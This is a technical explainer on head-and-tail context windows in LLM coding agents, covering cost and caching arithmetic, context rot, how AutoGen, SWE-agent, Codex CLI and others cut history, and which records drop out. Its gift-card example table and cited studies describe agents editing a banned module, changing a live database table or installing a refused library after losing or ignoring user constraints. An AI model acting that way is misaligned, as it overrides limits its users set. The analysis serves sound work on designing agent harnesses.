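# Head-and-tail context windows in LLM agents, and what is lost with the middle of a conversation

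## Why an agent's conversation is cut, and the ways of cutting it

An LLM agent is a large language model that carries out a task by calling tools. It opens files, runs commands or searches the web, and chooses its next step from the results. The transcript, the full record of this work, can grow longer than the model can take in at once. A head-and-tail context window shortens the transcript by keeping the first part and the most recent part and dropping the middle. Developers also shorten single long messages, such as test logs, this way. How much the agent loses depends on what was in the middle and whether the task later requires it.

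### One session, call by call

Agents run on a simple loop, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The model only turns text into more text. A second program, the harness, runs the tools and controls what text the model receives. When a user types a request, the harness builds a prompt that starts with the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the tool definitions, followed by notes about the machine, such as the current folder and permissions, and then the user's message. Software then splits this text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, each with a number in the model's vocabulary.

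The model's reply is either a final answer or a tool call, for example a request to list the files in a folder. In the second case the harness runs the command, appends the call and its result to the prompt, and queries the model again. The loop stops when the model produces a message for the user without asking for another tool. One model call, together with its reasoning, its tool calls and the results that come back, makes up a turn. (Bolin uses "turn" for the whole stretch from a user's message to the final answer, which can include hundreds of tool calls.)

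Codex's requests are stateless, so the harness resends the whole history every time. Call number 50 carries the instructions, the task and the results of all 49 turns before it. *The Devil Is in the Interface*, a study of how tool design affects coding agents, contains a formula for the total. In *The Devil Is in the Interface* (2026) the input tokens of a session with $T$ calls come to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big( b + \sum_{i<t} (m_i + r_i) \Big),$$

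where $b$ is the number of tokens in the opening, $m_i$ the number that the model produced at step $i$, and $r_i$ the number in the tool result that came back. If every turn adds the same amount $d$, the sum is $Tb + dT(T-1)/2$, which grows with the square of the number of turns. Take an opening of 5,000 tokens and 1,000 more per turn. After 100 turns the transcript is only 105,000 tokens long, but the model has processed about 5.5 million. Real sessions reach totals of this order: Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents*, cite an average of 8 million tokens and 154 turns per problem for one open model on a set of programming tasks.

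### Three reasons to shorten

The context window is the largest number of tokens that a model can handle in one call, including its output. Once the history exceeds this limit, the work cannot proceed (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026, *MarkovSim*). The limit has grown quickly. Anthropic lists 200,000 tokens for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and, in *Claude Opus 5*, a million for its successor. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000, of which at most 922,000 can be input. The 100-turn session above would fit into such a window several times over. Some customers quoted in Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* say that they no longer have to compact their sessions repeatedly, and one reports that its agent used fewer tokens overall after the window grew from 200,000 to 500,000. These are testimonials in a product announcement,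 but they are a reason not to assume that every agent's conversation needs cutting.

The second reason is cost, which depends on caching as well as the number of tokens. Providers store the computation for the beginning of a prompt and reuse it when the next prompt opens with exactly the same text. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra but $1 per million for cached ones, and doubles both rates for requests with more than 272,000 input tokens. *The Endless Exam* (2026), a mathematics benchmark, reports that Astra used 34.6 million input tokens over 69 evaluations, 31.5 million of them from the cache, and 0.45 million output tokens. At list prices, leaving surcharges aside, the cached input comes to about $31, the new input to another $31 and the output to $22. Without the cache, the input alone would have cost about $346. *CoACT* (2026), a paper on compressing tool results,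 points out that even with caching, each new token must still attend to the whole cached history, so the work per token keeps rising with length.

A cut interferes with this discount. Suppose a transcript has reached 200,000 tokens and the harness sends only a head of 10,000 and a tail of 30,000, moving the tail forward at every call. The cache still covers the head but not the tail, because the text after the head is different each time. The shortened prompt costs about 31 cents at Astra's rates, while the full transcript, nearly all of it cached, costs little more than 20. Cutting saves money only if the harness removes a lot at once and then leaves the shortened transcript alone for many calls. *You don't need long context* (2026) tested compaction at various thresholds and found that smaller windows generally meant more new input tokens and fewer cached ones.

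The third reason is that models tend to do worse as their input grows, well before the window is full. Anthropic defines this decline, known as context rot, as a loss of accurate recall as the number of tokens in the window rises, and says it affects all models, some less sharply than others. Researchers disagree about the cause. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on mathematics, question answering and coding. Performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input lengthened, even when the models could retrieve every relevant fact, and even when the experimenters replaced the irrelevant text with blank space or hid it from the model's attention.

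Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, repeated the hiding procedure and came to a different view. A model weighs each piece of its input by a share of attention, and the share that goes to the evidence is

$$\text{share} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{k} e^{\,u_k - v}},$$

where $v$ scores the match between the question and the evidence, and each $u_k$ scores one of the other tokens in the same way. A thousand unrelated tokens have low scores and barely move the fraction; a few near-copies of the evidence can halve it. Liu planted a sentence giving a secret code in up to 32,000 tokens of other text. With neutral filler around it, a model of 1.5 billion parameters answered correctly at least 96% of the time. With filler in the same format as the evidence, some of it giving rival codes, accuracy dropped to between 11% and 21%. Hiding the neutral filler did more harm than leaving it visible,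 which counts against reading the hidden-text result as an effect of length alone. Liu's own result comes from one artificial retrieval task and models of at most 3 billion parameters, and Liu allows that length may still hurt reasoning.

If Liu is right about the mechanism, it matters for agents because their transcripts are full of near-copies, such as the same file before and after an edit, or three test logs with different failures. Removing outdated near-copies should then help much more than removing text that is long but harmless. A head-and-tail window cuts by position, so it does not distinguish between the two.

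Newer models decline less on simple retrieval as inputs get longer. In its launch announcement for Astra, OpenAI reported results on a test with eight planted items. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5% on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 73.8% on longer ones, while Astra scored 100% and 96.3%. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the developer Simon Willison (2026) commented that OpenAI may have overcome a standing problem with long inputs, but he was relying on OpenAI's own figures and had not yet tried the model.

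Finding planted items is also easier than working through a long task, and findings on long tasks conflict. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared agents on tasks of 2 to 32 steps with an ordinary context, a compressed one, and one padded with extra text. Each doubling of the number of steps lowered the log-odds of success by 0.44 with the ordinary context, 0.40 with padding, and 0.69 with compression. The difference between the ordinary and padded conditions was within the noise. This suggests that success declines with the number of dependent steps, and that limiting the context makes the decline steeper. In *You don't need long context*, by contrast, small windows with compaction matched or beat the baseline at every setting for GPT-5.6 Sol, and at every setting but the tightest for Claude Opus 4.5, with best gains of 4.4 and 4.8 percentage points. On a second benchmark, of 300 programming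 problems, the largest gains were only 0.7 and 1.7 points. The first study tested a compressed context and the second tested compaction at a threshold, so neither measures the effect of head-and-tail cuts. Together they show that shortening a transcript is not in itself better or worse.

### Five ways to shorten one transcript

In a hypothetical session, a user asks a coding agent to make a failing invoice test pass without changing the database, and adds a second instruction while the agent is working.

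| Record | Content | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | System prompt | 4,000 |
| 2 | The user's task, with the ban on database changes | 100 |
| 3 | Search of the project and its results | 2,900 |
| 4 | The user's second message: exports must keep the old date format | 100 |
| 5 | Text of the invoice file | 9,000 |
| 6 | First test log | 12,000 |
| 7 | Edit to the invoice file | 900 |
| 8 | Second test log, with a new failure | 12,000 |
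| 9 | Text of the file that handles dates | 7,000 |

The transcript stands at 48,000 tokens, and the harness has to bring it under 30,000.

| Way of shortening | What the model receives | Tokens | What it no longer has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the beginning | Records 1–6 | 28,100 | The edit and everything after it |
| Keep the end (sliding window) | Records 7–9 | 19,900 | The system prompt and both user messages |
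| Keep both ends (head-and-tail window) | Records 1–2 and 7–9 | 24,000 | Records 3–6, including the date instruction |
| Mask old tool results | All records, with short placeholders for the results in 3, 5 and 6 | About 24,500 | The search results, the file text and the first log |
| Replace history with a summary | Record 1, a summary of 2–8, record 9 | About 12,000 | Whatever the summary left out |

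Keeping only the beginning rarely helps an agent, because it would go back to editing a file it has already edited. The sliding window keeps the recent work but drops the statement of its purpose, although in practice a harness may exempt the system prompt. The head-and-tail window and masking leave almost the same amount of context here, but masking also keeps the model's own record of what it did and a 100-token message from the user.

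In summary compaction, a model reads the history and writes a shorter version, choosing what to keep. This can save a lot of context space, but it can also omit details without warning. OpenAI acknowledges that each round may leave out why a fix failed or how a component behaves. Anthropic offers compaction and masking, which it calls clearing old tool results, as separate tools that developers can combine.

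All five operate across messages. A harness can also cut inside one message, for instance by keeping the first and last 2,000 tokens of the second test log and putting a marker between them that says 8,000 tokens are missing. *CoACT* makes the same distinction between compressing the whole trajectory and compressing the newest tool result before it joins the context. Compressing only the newest result leaves the earlier text unchanged, so the cache stays valid, but the model never receives the missing lines. A cut across messages usually removes text that the model has already seen and may have acted on.

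### The case for keeping both ends

The beginning of a session contains what the user asked for and what they forbade. No file on disk records this, so an agent that has lost the opening messages can only guess or ask. The end contains the latest edit, the failure it produced and the step in progress. Without these, the agent has to work out where it was before it can usefully continue.

Most of the middle, by contrast, is machine output. *In-Model Context Compression with Agentic Soft Tokens for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined real users' sessions with several current models and found that tool results took up the largest share of the context. *SWE-Pruner* (2026) analyzed one coding agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that reading operations accounted for 76.1% of its tokens. The agent has usually acted on this material already. If it needs a file again, it can reopen it,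 and the new copy will include any edits made since the first reading. Models also often make poor use of information in the middle of a long prompt, as *CORVUS* (2026) notes in its survey of earlier work, so text there may be less useful to begin with. Cutting the middle requires no second model call, and the remaining text keeps its original wording because no summarizer has paraphrased it.

The software company Atlassian argues for keeping the beginning and end of a conversation in its coding agent, Rovo Dev, under the motto "protect the edges". It says the first exchanges explain what the agent is trying to do and the latest ones explain what it should do next, while bulky, low-value output collects in between. Deleting the oldest messages first, as many simple systems do, can erase architectural constraints, acceptance criteria and the reason for the session. Atlassian also prefers pruning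 to summaries as a first step. Pruning is instant and free, and it leaves the surviving messages and tool calls in their original form, whereas a summary turns them all into prose and tends to lose the details of long tool results anyway. Atlassian acknowledges that pruned text is gone unless some surviving part of the conversation repeats it. It argues from experience and offers no measurements.

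The argument is weakest when the middle contains small, irreplaceable details. Tool results mix ordinary text with paths, identifiers and checksums that a later action may have to reproduce exactly, and *In-Model Context Compression with Agentic Soft Tokens for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* warns that a single wrong character in these can invalidate the action. Users may also give instructions after the opening message. Rovo Dev reduces part of this risk by removing large tool outputs from the middle before anything the user wrote. It stops pruning as soon as there is enough room, and summarizes only as a last resort. In the invoice session, this order would trim the first test log and the old file text but keep the user's instruction about dates, whereas a plain head-and-tail window would drop all three.

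## How head-and-tail windows are built in actual agent software

We can learn from a harness's source code exactly how it shortens its history, but not how much the cut harms the agent's performance. The simplest head-and-tail window is the HeadAndTailChatCompletionContext class in AutoGen, Microsoft's open-source library for building agents. Coding agents more often summarize their history, but several remove the middle of individual tool results.

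### AutoGen's rule for whole messages

In Microsoft's *autogen_core.model_context*, the reference for version 0.4.0 (January 2025), the class takes a head size and a tail size and shows the model that many messages from each end of the history. Neither size has a default, so developers must set both. The reference's description of the method that returns the messages mistakenly swaps the two ends, giving the head as the most recent messages and the tail as the oldest. Microsoft had not corrected this in a later development version.

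*Chapter 6*, a tutorial that a program generated from AutoGen's code, has a simplified listing of the method. The method copies the first $h$ messages and the last $m$, then subtracts both counts from the length of the history. If the result is zero or less, the head and tail meet or overlap, and the method returns the whole history. Without this check, a history of 14 messages with a head of 10 and a tail of 6 would contain messages 9 and 10 twice. If the result is positive, the method returns the head, a note such as "Skipped 9 messages." and the tail. The note is a user message with "System" as its source.

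AutoGen stores a tool call and its result as separate messages. The invoice session from the previous section then comes to 14 messages, with the system prompt held elsewhere:

| Message | Content |
|---|---|
| 1 | The user's task, with the ban on database changes |
| 2, 3 | Call to search the project; search results |
| 4 | The user's second message, about the date format |
| 5, 6 | Call to open the invoice file; its text |
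| 7, 8 | Call to run the tests; first test log |
| 9, 10 | Edit to the invoice file; confirmation |
| 11, 12 | Call to run the tests; second test log |
| 13, 14 | Call to open the date file; its text |

Small changes in the two sizes have large effects. The simplified listing would give these results:

| Head | Tail | Messages the model receives | Note | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1, 11–14 | Skipped 9 | The date instruction is gone |
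| 4 | 4 | 1–4, 11–14 | Skipped 6 | Both user messages survive |
| 2 | 4 | 1–2, 11–14 | Skipped 8 | The search call has no results |
| 1 | 3 | 1, 12–14 | Skipped 10 | The second test log has no call |
| 10 | 6 | 1–14 | None | Nothing is missing |

A head of four messages keeps the date instruction only because the user sent it early. If the user had sent it after the first test log, the head would have had to include that log and everything before it to keep the instruction. Limiting the number of messages also doesn't limit the number of tokens. The four-message tail contains about 19,000 tokens here, but it could as easily contain 200 or 100,000, so the class cannot guarantee that the prompt fits the model's context window.

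Whether the system prompt uses up part of the head depends on where the developer puts it. AutoGen's standard assistant has separate settings for the system message and the message store, as shown in version 0.5.6 of Microsoft's *Source code for autogen_agentchat.agents._assistant_agent*. With the system message kept separate, a head of one can hold the user's task. But the store also accepts system messages, and one added at the start takes the first place in the head. The example in *Chapter 6* does this with a system message, five chat messages, a head of one and a tail of two. The model receives the system message, the note, the assistant's second answer and the user's thanks. It receives neither of the user's questions, including the one that the remaining answer replies to.

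### Keeping tool calls with their results

Two of the settings in the table above separate a tool call from its result, which can confuse the model or cause the request to fail. In Microsoft's message format, each call has an identifier, and each result includes the identifier of the call it answers. Model providers use a similar pairing, and some reject a request in which a result has no matching call. In a post on shortening chat histories, Microsoft (2024) warned developers that function calls and their responses come in pairs, and advised them to keep the system message.

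A sliding window can separate a tool call from its result only at its oldest edge. AutoGen's version, as listed in *Chapter 6*, drops the first remaining message if it is a tool result. A head-and-tail window needs checks at two edges, because the middle may contain the result of the head's last call or the call that produced the tail's first result. The simplified listing for the head-and-tail class omits these checks, so it doesn't show what the released class does at either edge. A developer can avoid the problem by moving each boundary until it falls between complete turns, or by counting turns instead of messages. GrayXu's *Cut context*, a small add-on for the chat program Open WebUI, counts turns. Version 0.1.1 has separate limits for the first and last turns, and the limit for the first turns is four by default.

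AutoGen has another class that removes the middle, this time to meet a token limit. Microsoft added it in version 0.4.10 as an experimental component and soon had to fix it. The original code permanently removed messages from the stored history. After the fix, in Microsoft's *Fix token limited model context*, the class copies the history and repeatedly removes the middle message from the copy until the rest fits. The program therefore keeps the removed messages, though the model still can't see them.

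Suppose the 14 messages, which total 44,000 tokens, must fit into 26,000 to leave room for the system prompt under the 30,000-token limit used earlier. The class first removes message 8, the first test log, and then message 7, the call that produced it. It then removes message 9, the edit, and message 6, the text of the invoice file, and stops with about 22,000 tokens left. Both user messages remain, but message 5 is now a call without a result, and message 10 is a confirmation without an edit. The code checks for an orphaned tool result only at the very start of the list, so it misses message 10, and it never checks for orphaned calls. It also adds no note that messages were removed.

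### The same cut inside one tool result

Applying the rule inside a single tool result avoids the pairing problem, because the call and its shortened result both stay in place. Live-SWE-agent, a coding agent from 2025, keeps the first 5,000 and the last 5,000 characters once a command's output reaches 10,000. Hugging Face's agent library smolagents, in its 2025 versions, removes the middle of any observation longer than 20,000 characters. An earlier version of Codex CLI, the command-line form of OpenAI's coding agent, limited each output to 256 lines or 10 KiB, whichever came first.

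If a test log has 1,000 lines and the line limit is split evenly, the model receives lines 1 to 128 and lines 873 to 1,000, and loses the 744 lines between them. The start of the log usually shows which tests ran and with what settings, and the end usually has the totals and the names of the failed tests. If the first of several errors is printed at line 400, the agent's context will probably show that a test failed but not why.

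In practice, the byte limit would often have applied before the line limit, because 256 lines fit into 10 KiB only if they average no more than 40 bytes each. At 60 bytes a line, an even split of 10 KiB keeps about 85 lines at each end of the log and drops about 830 from the middle. For the same log, Live-SWE-agent's limit keeps about 83 lines at each end, and the smolagents limit, divided equally, keeps about 166.

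OpenAI later moved from lines and bytes to tokens. Its prompting guide for the Codex models recommends limiting each tool result to about 10,000 tokens, half from the beginning and half from the end, with a note in the middle giving the number of tokens removed. Developers can estimate the token count by dividing the number of bytes by four. The guide recommends this format because it stays close to what the models saw in training. That is a reason for other harnesses to use it with these models, but it is not evidence that the two ends of a log contain the most useful lines.

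Strands Agents, Amazon's toolkit for building agents, leaves more of the choice to the developer. Strands Agents' *Context Management* describes an automatic mode that compresses the context at a fixed threshold. A developer can combine this mode with a sliding window, which holds 30 messages in one example. In a second mode, the model itself triggers any shortening of its context. Neither the automatic compression nor the sliding window keeps a fixed head.

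### Choices that designers make

Two surveys of source code describe agents that keep both ends of their history but treat the middle differently from AutoGen. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) examines 13 open-source coding agents. One of them, SWE-agent, has a rule that keeps the first observation (what the agent gets back from a command) and the last $N$, and elides the rest. This is close to masking, because the rule shortens only the observations and keeps the agent's own replies.

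*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026) studied eleven harnesses as they stood in July 2026. Nous Research's Hermes keeps the first three messages and a tail measured in tokens, and uses a second model to summarize the messages in between. The summary is limited to 5% of the context window or 12,000 tokens, whichever is less. Hermes then closes the session in its database and opens a new one that points back to it, so the full text of the middle remains on disk.

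| Software and date | Unit | What stays | In place of the middle | When the cut happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen 0.4.0, head-and-tail class (January 2025) | Messages | First $h$ and last $m$, with no defaults | A count of skipped messages | Every call, once the history exceeds $h + m$ |
| AutoGen 0.4.10, token-limited class (2025) | Tokens | Both ends, as far as they fit | Nothing | Every call over the limit |
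| SWE-agent (as surveyed in April 2026) | Observations | First and last $N$ | Elided observations | Every step, or at longer intervals |
| Hermes (July 2026) | Messages for the head, tokens for the tail | First three messages and recent work | A summary | At a threshold |
| Live-SWE-agent (2025) | Characters in one result | 5,000 at each end | A count of elided characters | When the result comes back |
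| Codex CLI, earlier cap (2025) | Lines and bytes in one result | 256 lines or 10 KiB | A truncation marker | When the result comes back |

A window can be measured in characters, lines or tokens, and each unit has a weakness. Characters are easy to count, but cutting by characters can split a file path or a number. Cutting by lines avoids this but is useless for a file that is one enormous line. The model's limit is set in tokens, but counting them exactly requires the right tokenizer. According to Barbaste and colleagues, the coding agent OpenCode has no tokenizer in its code and estimates the token count by dividing the number of characters by four. Google's Gemini CLI adjusts its estimates using the token counts that the model's API reports.

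How much to keep from each end depends on what is being cut. An equal split is a reasonable guess for the output of an unknown command, since the important lines may be at either end. In a whole session, the opening messages are usually short and the recent work is long, so a small head and a large tail make more sense, as in Hermes. But a small head can miss the task if the first few messages are greetings or a clarifying question and the task comes in the fifth.

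A harness can also protect the opening of a conversation without reserving places for it. Barbaste and colleagues found that Mistral Vibe, the coding agent of the French company Mistral, puts the user's earlier messages back next to the summary each time it compacts. In the invoice session, this would preserve the date instruction wherever it appeared. Rombaut found that when Codex CLI compacts between two user turns, it reinserts the initial context at the start of the next turn, but when it runs out of room in the middle of a task, it inserts that context just above the last user message, the position the model was trained on.

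Some markers help more than others. A model that sees a count of skipped messages can tell that its record has a gap, but not that the gap contains a user's instruction or a file it might need again. A count of characters missing from a known command's output is more useful, because the agent can run the command again and ask for a narrower range of lines. Only experiments can establish whether agents do this.

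### Why a moving cut spoils prompt caching

A tail that moves at every call loses the cache discount, as the previous section showed, because the provider can reuse stored computation only up to the first token that differs. The provider stores two vectors for each token, a key and a value, which the model's attention layers compute and then use when processing later tokens. These vectors depend on the text before the token as well as on the token itself, so they can't be reused after a change, even where the later words are the same.

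AutoGen's head-and-tail class changes the prompt just after the head at every call. If one prompt contains "Skipped 9 messages." and the agent then makes another tool call, the next prompt contains "Skipped 11 messages." The cached prompt can be reused only up to that number. Leaving out the count would not help, because the oldest messages in the tail also drop out each time.

SWE-agent has a setting, called polling, that reduces this cost. Without it, Rombaut explains, every new observation changes what the rule elides and invalidates the cache. With a polling value of $p$, the cut moves only once every $p$ steps, and between moves the prompt only grows at its end. If the tail has $M$ tokens right after a cut and each turn adds $d$, the average number of uncached tokens per call is

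$$\frac{M + (p-1)\,d}{p}.$$

For the 200,000-token transcript in the previous section, with a head of 10,000 tokens, a tail of 30,000 and 1,000 more per turn, the uncached part averages 30,000 tokens when the cut moves at every call and 3,900 when it moves every ten calls. The ten-call interval lowers the cost per call from the earlier 31 cents to about 8, which is also well below the cost of sending the full transcript from the cache. The cost is lowest, at a little over 7 cents, with an interval of about 23 calls. Longer intervals cost more because the tail keeps growing between cuts. Moving the cut less often also gives the agent some extra context, since its tail grows from 30,000 to 39,000 tokens over a ten-call interval. These figures assume that the provider keeps the cache alive between calls and charges nothing extra for storing it. Experiments with real agents are needed to confirm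 the saving.

Other harnesses delay their cuts in different ways. In the July 2026 version of OpenCode that Barbaste and colleagues examined, optional pruning of old tool outputs protects the newest 40,000 tokens and runs only if it can recover more than 20,000. *CTXAgent* (2026), a study of agents that manage their own context, cites an analysis of a harness with five layers of shortening, from limits on single results to full compaction. One of the middle layers takes the cache and elapsed time into account. A cut inside a new tool result leaves the cache intact, so it doesn't need to be delayed.

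Agent software usually summarizes a conversation only when it reaches a length threshold, and many sessions never reach it. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding-agent workloads, identified compactions in recorded sessions by looking for sudden drops of at least 64,000 tokens near a session's peak. It found at least one compaction in 4.5% of Claude sessions and 18.4% of Codex sessions, and attributes the difference to Codex's shorter context. Sessions with at least one compaction averaged 3.7. By contrast, an AutoGen window with a head of four messages and a tail of four starts dropping messages at the ninth, regardless of how much room is left in the model's context.

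### How common the rule is

Coding agents rarely use a plain head-and-tail window over the history. Barbaste and colleagues found that seven of the eleven harnesses they studied summarize when the context reaches a threshold: Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, Mistral Vibe, Hermes, Pi and OpenCode. By their description, only Hermes also keeps a fixed number of opening messages. The others usually keep a recent part word for word and replace everything before it with a summary. Gemini CLI starts summarizing at 50% of the model's limit and keeps the latest 30% of the history. Pi starts when 16,384 tokens are left and keeps the latest 20,000. OpenCode keeps the last two user turns.

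Outside these seven, Aider summarizes the older half of any history longer than 1,024 tokens, and may repeat the process up to three levels deep. OpenHands lets developers choose among several methods, including summarization. Mini-SWE-agent, a coding agent of about 100 lines that researchers use as a baseline, does not shorten its history.

Rombaut's 13 agents show more variety, partly because several of them exist mainly to run benchmarks:

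| Way of handling the history | Agents |
|---|---|
| Summary at a threshold | Aider, OpenHands, Gemini CLI, Codex CLI, OpenCode |
| Summary when the model asks for one, or at a threshold | Cline |
| Deletion by fixed rules | SWE-agent, DARS-Agent |
| Selection of recent material within a token budget | Moatless Tools |
| Short separate histories or limited search rounds | Prometheus, AutoCodeRover |
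| No shortening, with a crash if the history gets too long | Mini-SWE-agent |
| No running history to shorten | Agentless |

DARS-Agent began as a copy of SWE-agent's code and adds a rule that keeps the last five observations. The two surveys together cover 18 agents, six of which appear in both. Two of the 18, SWE-agent and Hermes, clearly offer a rule that keeps both ends of the history, and DARS-Agent may have inherited one. Unlike AutoGen's class, none of these three simply deletes whole messages from the middle. In a smaller comparison, *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) similarly found that all five harnesses it examined compact their history.

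AutoGen is in neither survey because it is a general library for building agents. Barbaste and colleagues also checked whether any of their eleven harnesses imported such a library, including AutoGen, and none did. AutoGen's head-and-tail class is therefore useful for studying the rule, but it is a poor guide to what most coding agents do. Some developers presumably use the class in agents built for other purposes, but we can't tell how many from these surveys.

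These counts concern the whole history, and cuts inside single tool results may be much more common. Both surveys list mini-SWE-agent as having no way to shorten its history, but Live-SWE-agent, which is built on it, removes the middle of every long command output.

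## Which records fall out of the window: arithmetic and theory

Under a plain head-and-tail rule, only a message's position decides whether the model still receives it, so we can work out in advance how long each message will last. Let $h$ be the number of messages in the head and $m$ the number in the tail. When the transcript has $n$ messages, the tail starts at message $n-m+1$. A message $i$ outside the head is therefore visible only while

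$$n \le i + m - 1,$$

and it drops out when message $i+m$ arrives.

The head size does not appear in this formula, so a larger head permanently keeps more of the opening but does not change how long later messages last. A head-and-tail window is in effect a sliding window with a pinned beginning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, describes a related method that pins the system prompt and the first user message but ranks everything else by importance, which a head-and-tail window does not do.

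"The middle" is a slightly misleading name, because it covers every message after the opening that is followed by at least $m$ others, where $m$ is the length of the tail. In a session of 1,000 messages with a tail of 20, message 980 is already in the middle, although about 98% of the session comes before it.

### A session of 60 messages

Suppose a user asks an agent to add gift card payments to an online shop and to show the card balance at the top of every page. The system prompt is message 1 and this request is message 2. The harness uses a head of two messages and a tail of 20. After 60 messages, the model receives messages 1, 2 and 41 to 60, and the harness leaves out messages 3 to 40.

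At message 12 the user writes "do not touch the billing module". This instruction drops out of the prompt when message 32 arrives. If each turn adds a tool call and a result, the instruction is present for ten model calls. After that, nothing in the prompt mentions the ban unless someone has repeated it. If the agent restates the ban at message 30, that copy drops out when message 50 arrives.

When the tail is measured in tokens, as in Hermes, a message survives as long as it and everything after it fit into the tail's budget. With a 30,000-token tail, three test logs of 12,000 tokens each would push out a short instruction that came before them, whereas dozens of short messages might leave it in place.

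### When the agent needs several records at once

Suppose the agent's next step depends on one earlier message, which is equally likely to be any of the 60. The window contains 22 of them, so the chance that the message is still there is 22/60, or about 37%. If the step depends on two messages, the chance that both are there is $(22/60)(21/59)$, about 13%. For three it is about 4.5%. In general, for $k$ messages, the chance is

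$$\frac{\binom{h+m}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} \approx \left(\frac{h+m}{n}\right)^{k}.$$

For a 50% chance of keeping all three, the window would have to include 48 of the 60 messages. Agents often take steps that depend on several earlier messages. To repair a failing refund test, the agent may need the test log, the reason an earlier repair failed and the user's limit on which files it may edit. With only two of these, it may repeat the failed repair or edit a forbidden file.

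But in practice, related records, such as an edit and the test that follows it, are often close together rather than at random positions. If all the needed records lie outside the head, they are all in view exactly when the oldest one is. Two adjacent records therefore have almost the same chance of surviving as one.

Agents also tend to work in a particular order. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to public logging. After a user's request, agents usually began by reading and searching, then moved on to edits and build commands. The text of a file is therefore often recent when the agent edits it, and the task is usually in the head. For both reasons, the random calculation is too pessimistic.

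Users also give instructions after the opening, and these can stay in force until the end. In the sessions with Claude Code, users pushed back after about 46% of prompts. The tool call that ends planning and starts execution made up 14.7% of the last calls before users interrupted the agent, but only 0.1% of all calls. A user who reads a plan and then limits it does so after the agent has explored the project, so a head of two or three messages usually won't include that instruction.

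*Programming by Chat* (2026), an analysis of 11,579 sessions in code editors, similarly found that users' corrections added constraints they had not stated before, so the requirements were spread over the dialogue. A rule that protects only the first request therefore protects only part of what the user asked for. How much this matters depends on how far agents need to look back in the conversation, which only experiments can measure.

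### The records at risk

In the gift-card session, the missing 38 messages could include these:

| Message | Record | Drops out at message | What the agent may do without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | A fact read once: the card provider expects amounts in cents | 26 | Charge 50 cents instead of 50 dollars |
| 12 | A scope limit: do not touch the billing module | 32 | Edit the module because that is the shortest route |
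| 18 | An approval with a condition: the agent may change the customer table, but only in the test database | 38 | Change the live table, or ask again |
| 24 | A failed attempt and its cause: storing balances in a cache broke refunds | 44 | Try the cache again |
| 28 | A refusal: the user blocks the installation of a new library | 48 | Try to install it another way |
| 31 | A decision and its reason: one card per order, because the provider cannot split refunds | 51 | Allow several cards as an improvement |
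| 35 | A promise: the agent will turn a disabled test back on | 55 | Finish with the test still off |
| 36 | A correction: the user no longer wants the balance on every page | 56 | Build the balance display anyway |

The example is invented, but studies of recorded sessions use similar categories. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users of coding agents, distinguishes messages that correct the agent, reject its work, interrupt it or redirect it. It counts refusing to allow a tool call as a rejection.

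Message 36 shows a problem that a plain sliding window would not have. The original request for a balance display is still in the head, but the message that canceled it has been dropped. A sliding window would have dropped both. With the head-and-tail window, the outdated request looks current to the model, and the more faithfully the agent follows its prompt, the more likely it is to build a display the user no longer wants.

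*StateWise* (2026) trains models to follow rules that change during a conversation. Each rule has a type and a setting, such as a limit of 80 words, and later messages can add, amend or revoke it. A conversation counts as a success only if the model satisfies every active rule at every turn, without relapsing. A model needs the whole series of changes to know which rules are active, but a head-and-tail window may keep the message that adds a rule and drop the one that revokes it. *StateWise* concerns the form of written replies in short conversations and does not test head-and-tail windows.

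Changes of goal are not rare in real coding sessions. Baumann and colleagues classified users by their behavior, with one category for those who redirected the goal partway through. This category accounted for 4.6% of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the committed code, and 8.0% of other sessions. A language model assigned the labels, so the figures are approximate.

It is harder to say how often agents fail because they have lost such records. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a language model to search 20,574 sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly objected to an agent's conduct. They attributed 4.30% of these episodes to context loss, meaning that the agent had not carried earlier information forward, as when one agent deleted something the developer had asked it to preserve. In 38.33% of episodes, the agent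 violated an explicit constraint, and nearly three quarters of these were labelled as failures to follow an instruction that the agent had clearly received.

These figures suggest that most broken constraints have causes other than a shortened context. But the labels for causes agreed with the experts' in only 72% of cases, and the logs contain messages and tool calls, not the exact prompt the model received each time. An instruction could appear in the log but be missing from the prompt, and its violation might then be mislabeled as disobedience. The study also misses failures that the developer never noticed or mentioned.

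### What the agent can get back

Losing a record does less harm if a copy exists elsewhere. Of the eight records in the table, only the provider's rule about cents has a full copy, which is in the provider's documentation. The agent can recover the rule by reopening that page, if the page still exists and has not changed.

The agent can partly recover three records. The code shows that an order takes only one card, but perhaps not why. The test file shows that a test is off, but not that the agent promised to turn it back on. The agent undid the cache edit, so it would have to repeat the attempt to find out again that the cache breaks refunds. It could have recovered this record fully if it had committed the failed version with an explanation.

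The other four exist only in the conversation: the ban on the billing module, the condition on the database change, the refusal of the library and the canceled display. The agent could recover them only by asking the user, which agents seldom do. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of its responses.

An agent also needs a reason to look for a missing record. If it has to edit a file whose text is missing, it can tell that it needs the file, but a prompt that has lost a ban looks the same as one from a session that never had one. *SemaClaw* (2026), a paper on personal agents, warns that simple truncation can remove early constraints that still apply, so that an agent contradicts its own commitments without any sign that something is wrong. Keeping the head protects constraints in the first few messages, but truncation can still remove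 later ones.

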